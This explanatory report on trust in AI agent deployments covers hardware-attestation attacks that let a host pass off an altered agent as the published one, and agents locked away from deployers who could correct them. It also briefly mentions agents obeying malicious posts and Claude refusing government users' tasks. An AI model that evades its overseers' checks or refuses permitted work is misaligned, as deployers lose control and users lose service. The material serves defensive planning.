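None of these designs leaves an outsider with nobody to trust.

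| Party | Protected hardware (TEE_HEE, AEGIS) | Web proofs (VET) | Several operators (Olas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, or cloud company that signs attestations | Trusted | Trusted only if the notary uses such hardware | Not needed |
| Author of the code | Trusted, unless someone reviews the code well | Same | Same |
| Verifier | Whoever compiles the code and compares hashes | Whoever checks the proof, and the notary | The other operators |
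| Certificate authorities | Vouch for the model provider's address | Same | Same, if the agent uses web services |
| Model provider | Trusted to run the named model | Same | Same, if the operators share one |
| Host | Can stop the agent, and may be able to attack the hardware | Can choose which outputs to show | Up to a third can misbehave |

People can easily forget that they are trusting a verifier, because the check seems automatic. Few followers of TEE_HEE would have compiled its code, so most would have relied on someone else's word that the hashes matched. AEGIS requires the operator to record every version of its program in a public log, which makes it hard to show one customer a different program from everyone else's.

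### Attacks on the hardware

All the entries for protected hardware assume that the host can't break into it, but researchers repeatedly showed in 2025 and 2026 that this is possible.

Most of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to a shared weakness in how the processor encrypts memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can match encrypted values to known data and work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, the attacker can sign an attestation for any program. According to the Ritual employee's essay, a forged attestation with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level in the attack described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang,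 Seto and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | $50 device, older DDR4 memory | Reads or alters Intel enclaves; plants back doors in AMD virtual machines |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 of equipment and 45 minutes, DDR4 | Forged attestations for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | About $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes, current DDR5 memory | Forged attestations for Intel TDX |
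| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the host's software only | Reads and alters AMD virtual machines; forged attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 device, DDR5, and control of the host's software | Interferes with Intel and AMD virtual machines; forged TDX attestations |

Unlike TEE.fail, the attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses the interposer to make the memory module discard a write, leaving the old contents in place. The processor can confirm that a page is encrypted but not that it is the latest version, so it accepts the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to keep old data in the tables that control which memory a virtual machine can reach. Their virtual machine could then reach the record of its own measurement and replace it with a trusted program's measurement. Intel's firmware signed a valid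 statement containing the false value.

That defeats the comparison step, because a host could run an altered agent and an outsider who checked everything properly would conclude that it was the published one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers could read other customers' memory only in TDX's default mode. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that even the stricter mode didn't prevent the forged measurement.

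Chipmakers don't regard physical attacks as flaws to be fixed. Intel, AMD and Arm told the researchers behind Battering RAM that their products aren't meant to defend against such attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). After the TEE.fail attack, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures, and Intel repeated its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). A software update can't change how the processor encrypts memory, so affected machines will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

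These replies match the companies' stated limits, but customers buy the technology partly to keep data from the company that owns the machine. Technicians at a large data centre already have access to machines that an outside thief would struggle to reach. De Meulemeester and colleagues also identify tampering during delivery and access compelled by governments as risks. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack.

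XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious host redirects the AMD security processor's memory reads and writes to a device that the host controls. The start-up checks then pass even though the protections were never set up. The attack needs no physical access, so guarding the hardware doesn't prevent it.

The connection to a protected machine can also be the weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the client a genuine machine's attestation while the client encrypted its data to a compromised machine. AEGIS also relies on such a tie, so its customers should want it tested against this attack.

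*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machine's location to guard against physical attacks. Intel has published a similar scheme in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A forged attestation from a machine in somebody's basement would then fail. But the outsider would have to trust the operator not to attack its own machine, which makes the host a trusted party again. Such a statement is useful when the host has no connection to the agent's developer, but it would be worthless if the developer hosted the agent personally.

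### An agent that nobody can repair

Locking out the deployer also prevents them from fixing the agent. If the model starts obeying malicious posts, a deployer with ordinary access can change its instructions or revoke its permissions, but one who is locked out can only watch or shut it down. The hardware attacks make this worse, because an agent on a vulnerable processor needs to move to a safer one, and it can't take its passwords along unless the published program includes a way to transfer them. People whom the agent harms will also expect someone to be responsible for it, and a deployer who gave up control can use that to deny responsibility.

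The existing designs therefore leave somebody with some power, and each choice costs outsiders something.

| Power that somebody keeps | Example | What outsiders still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a set time | TEE_HEE revealed the account's credentials to its developers after seven days | They can't tell who writes later posts |
| Stopping but not changing | TEE_HEE's developers could switch off its machine; an Olas owner can shut the agent down | The owner can stop the agent just before a decision it dislikes |
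| Changing, but only in public | AEGIS customers check each new version of the relay before using it | They may not check carefully, or in time |

The seven-day limit let TEE_HEE's developers correct mistakes, but it also meant the agent had sole control of the account for only a week. The published plan doesn't mention releasing the wallet key. If the key existed only in the protected machine, switching that machine off would have made the money permanently inaccessible.

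Olas assumes that the owner is honest. The owner locks up a deposit, but its purpose is to make sure the owner releases the operators' deposits at the end. The owner's deposit doesn't compensate people who relied on the agent.

Public changes seem the best compromise for an agent that handles other people's money, because the developer can repair faults but can't do so secretly. If the program enforces a waiting period, anyone who objects to a new version can withdraw before it takes effect. A waiting period would delay urgent repairs, so the developer would also need the power to stop the agent immediately. AEGIS lets a customer accept any new version signed by a key the customer already trusts. This saves the customer from reading the code, but whoever holds the key can replace the relay.

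The invoice agent's company has no reason to give up control of the agent, because it is responsible for the payments and has to be able to stop them. It could still give suppliers some evidence by comparing invoice, order and register in protected hardware and attaching a signed statement to each rejection, showing that the published rules had produced the rejection from the data supplied. A supplier would then know that nobody had overruled the check, but not whether the company had entered the right order or left another invoice unread.

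## Which parties should a deployer remove, confine or keep?

The invoice agent's company stopped using a search company, confined the skill author and left the bank still able to misdirect a payment on its own. Another company might treat the same parties differently because it has more at stake, fewer technical staff or a supplier it can't replace. A deployer has six choices for each party on its list.

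| Choice | Example from the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the party | No web search | The agent loses whatever the party supplied |
| Replace it | An employee reads scanned invoices instead of a text-recognition company | The employee can misread or leak them |
| Confine it | The PDF scripts run without a network connection | The scripts can still return a false figure |
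| Require a second party's agreement | The invoice and the clerk's register must show the same account | The two parties may collude, or fail from one cause |
| Verify its conduct | A weekly test of the model's tool choices | The test may miss the misconduct or find it too late |
| Accept it, with a contract and a means of redress | The bank | Compensation may not cover the loss |

### Four questions about each party

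Four questions help a deployer decide between these choices:

- What is the worst the party could do alone?
- Would anyone notice?
- Could the company undo the damage?
- What would the party's absence cost?

Slow detection can make a loss much larger. Suppose one party could divert payments up to the agent's limit of $20,000 a day. The company could lose $600,000 if it found out only when suppliers complained 30 days later, but at most $20,000 if an employee compared payments with an independent record every day.

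The company can combine its answers into a rough yearly cost for each choice:

yearly cost = c + Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ × (1 − rᵢ)

c is the cost of the choice itself, such as staff time. The sum covers every party that could still cause the harm, including any that the choice adds. For each party, p is the yearly chance of misconduct or error, L is the loss before somebody notices, and r is the share the company would recover.

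If p is 1% and the company would recover half, the expected loss is $3,000 a year without the daily comparison and $100 with it. The comparison is therefore worth up to $2,900 a year. These figures are invented. In practice p is usually a guess, so the company should check whether its decision would change if p were ten times higher. It should also reject any choice that risks a loss it couldn't survive, even if the average cost is low.

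The formula works less well for secrets. The company can't take back a copied price list, and it may never learn who copied it, so a right to compensation is worth little. The table applies the four questions to five parties as they were before the restrictions.

| Party | Worst it could do alone | Would anyone notice? | Could the company undo it? | Cost of its absence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
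| Operator of the skill site | Replace the skill with a malicious one | Perhaps not | Not if prices leak | Low, since the company can keep a copy | Remove |
| Skill author | Alter figures and copy prices | Perhaps not | Not if prices leak | Somebody has to write new scripts | Confine |
| Clerk, once the register decides which account to pay | Enter a false account | When the supplier complains | Sometimes | The company needs a register | Require agreement |
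| Bank | Misdirect a payment | When the supplier complains | Often, through the contract | No payments | Accept |
| Model provider | Copy prices and alter tool calls | Probably not | Not if prices leak | No agent without a model | Compare the routes to a model |

### Three routes to a model

The company could connect directly to a model provider, connect through its own gateway, or run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines. The comparison below keeps the existing payment checks in all three cases, so a false answer from the model cannot redirect a payment by itself. The options differ mainly in who can disclose the suppliers' prices.

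| | Direct connection | Company gateway | Open-weight model on the company's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts go | Rented machine to provider | Rented machine to gateway to provider | They stay on the company's machines |
| Who could disclose prices alone | Email provider, model provider, provider's registrar, cloud company, administrators, gateway's maintainers, harness developer | The same, except the harness developer | Email provider, administrators, gateway's maintainers |
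| Number of such parties | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Yearly chance of disclosure at 1% each | 6.8% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

The gateway's maintainers appear in the first column because the gateway still checks payments, and the amounts reveal prices. The harness developer appears there because, even if a network rule limits the rented machine to the model provider's address, a malicious harness could log in to that provider with somebody else's key and leave the prices in that person's account. The gateway prevents this by discarding any key it receives and adding the company's own.

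If the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it no longer has to trust the provider, its staff or its registrar. It has to move the harness there too, or the cloud company will still be able to read every prompt. The company also has to start trusting the publisher of the weights, the site that distributes them and the developers of the software that runs the model. None of them can disclose prices on its own if the gateway blocks every other connection, but any of them could make the model handle invoices badly.

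The publisher has less power than a provider in one respect, because the company can check the hash of the weights it downloaded, while a provider can change a hosted model at any time. The publisher may not be the trainer, since anyone can upload a compressed or altered copy. The company should therefore download the file from the trainer's own account.

The company's administrators gain the most power, because they now control the model and can read all its traffic. If the extra work raised their chance of failing from 1% to about 4%, the yearly chance of disclosure would return to 5.9%, the same as with the gateway. A company with a small technical staff may therefore gain nothing from running its own model, and it would also have to pay for the machines. A company that already runs sensitive systems well has a stronger case for running its own model.

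Some customers can run a closed model where its developer can't access it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how US defence agencies use Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security work. According to Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, the company can't view the agencies' prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. It can change the model only by supplying a new one, which cloud providers and the agencies test before approving. This largely limits Anthropic's influence to new versions, but the agencies still depend on whoever runs the machines.

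### Why a gateway concentrates credentials

The invoice agent's gateway gives the company one place to grant access, record requests and cancel keys. It also holds the keys to the model provider, the order database and the bank, so one break-in could expose all three.

Suppose three separate programs each held one key and each had an independent 1% chance of a break-in per year. An attacker would get at least one key in 3.0% of years and all three in 0.0001%. If a single gateway with the same 1% chance held all three keys, the attacker would get all of them in 1% of years. The gateway makes the theft of at least one key less likely, but it makes the theft of every key 10,000 times as likely. The gateway's actual risk may be higher than 1%, since a program with many keys is an attractive target. The flaws in LiteLLM that exposed every provider key on a server show how much an attacker can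 get from one break-in.

The invoice agent's keys already have narrow rights, which limits the damage an intruder could do. The company could also use one gateway for payments and another for model traffic. An intruder in the model gateway could then read prices but wouldn't find the bank key. The company would have to maintain two programs, so the split is worthwhile only if it can keep both up to date.

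### How industry and official guidance divide the work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility. The table lists the brief's five groups alongside the invoice agent's parties.

| Group | Role in the brief | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anticipate how others will deploy their models, and work on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning | The model's trainer |
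| Deployers | Use sandboxes and narrow permissions, monitor behaviour, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate | The company |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply parts for others to integrate | The skill author, the MCP server's developer and the harness developer |
| Third parties | Run services that agents deal with, and possibly detect the limits of an agent's authority | The bank |
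| Users | Choose the agent's tasks, and grant or revoke permissions | The accounts manager |

In the invoice agent's original configuration, any one of the tool or harness providers could misdirect a payment. The brief describes these providers but gives them no security duties of their own, and it doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. A deployer that wants a tool's author to report a break-in or compensate it for a loss therefore has to put that in a contract, or confine the tool so that the deployer doesn't depend on the author's cooperation.

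The Frontier Model Forum recommends fixed limits outside the model's reasoning. It also warns that approvals can create an illusion of oversight if people click through them. The company should therefore count an approval as a second party's agreement only if the reviewer has the time and information to judge what they are approving.

US government guidance on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which invites comments and sets no requirements for deployers. NIST asks organisations how they should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.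 Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST proposes a demonstration with commercially available products, leading to a practical guide. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a summary by co-author Galluzzo (2026) of a conference session on the next steps, planned for 10 November.

It addresses a problem with common login systems, which the Frontier Model Forum says assume predictable software and a single authenticated user or machine. Each of the invoice agent's drafts involves both the manager who started the task and the agent that carried it out. If both use the manager's account, the company can't tell from its logs which of them made a change, and it can't cut off the agent without also locking out the manager. The company can avoid both problems now by giving the agent its own account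 and recording who started each task.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Public bodies also decide which model providers to exclude, and a deployer may have to follow their decisions. In 2026 the US Department of War excluded Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

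On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged its actions in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
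| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of national security systems | Also extracting data or otherwise manipulating covered technology |
| Required finding | No less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Decision | Unlawful: Northern District of California, 27 August | Lawful: D.C. Circuit, 25 September, by two votes to one |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no technical reason to single out Anthropic. The department first argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It later dropped that argument and relied on the risk that Anthropic would supply a sabotaged new version, a risk many software vendors also pose. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. The court concluded that the statute covers covert sabotage, not open insistence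 on contract terms, and that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The court also found no discussion of less intrusive measures in the department's records. The official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's rules made its intelligence under secretary responsible for the assessment. A deployer can avoid this conflict of interest by having someone who isn't negotiating the contract assess the supplier.

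The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the broader statute. The majority observed that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

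The courts also described similar events differently. The California court found that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from Claude's ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve them. It noted that Anthropic had told the department it did not object to the overseas operation.

The disagreement is partly about which property the department wanted to protect. One possibility is that nobody secretly alters the model, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic was a special threat to that. Another is that the model does every lawful task the department gives it. A provider can openly break this second property, without anyone else's help, by training its model to refuse some tasks. Whether Congress meant such refusals to count as a supply chain risk is a legal question that the technical facts can't settle.

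Neither ruling has ended the dispute. After the August ruling, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

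Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would bar the government from designating a domestic company as a risk because it declined contract terms.

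### Technical evidence, jurisdiction and policy

A deployer that reads about an exclusion should find out which kind of reason supports it. Technical evidence concerns what a party has done or can do, for example that free routers led to somebody using planted keys. Such evidence applies to any customer with a similar system, but a fix can make it outdated.

Excluding a party by jurisdiction means excluding it because of which government could compel it to act. This requires no evidence of past misconduct, and a software fix doesn't remove the concern. The deployer should still ask what that government could make the party do. Running a foreign provider's open weights on the deployer's own machines removes the risk that the provider must hand over customers' prompts, but not the risk that the trainer had to build in a backdoor.

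Policy reasons concern whether the customer accepts the provider's terms or conduct. They can be a good reason to choose another supplier, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to do that. But a customer with different needs can learn little about security from them, so the Pentagon's decision is weak evidence on whether Claude would leak the invoice agent's prices.

A company that sells to the Pentagon may have to comply with the restrictions on Claude anyway. They cover contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.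 A contractor that uses an API router would also need to know whether the router ever sends its requests to Claude.

An exclusion can take effect faster than a company can replace a model. Trump's order gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to stop using Anthropic's products, but the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The invoice agent's company can prepare by testing a second model on its own invoices, keeping that provider's key switched off, and making sure employees can process payments by hand for a few days.
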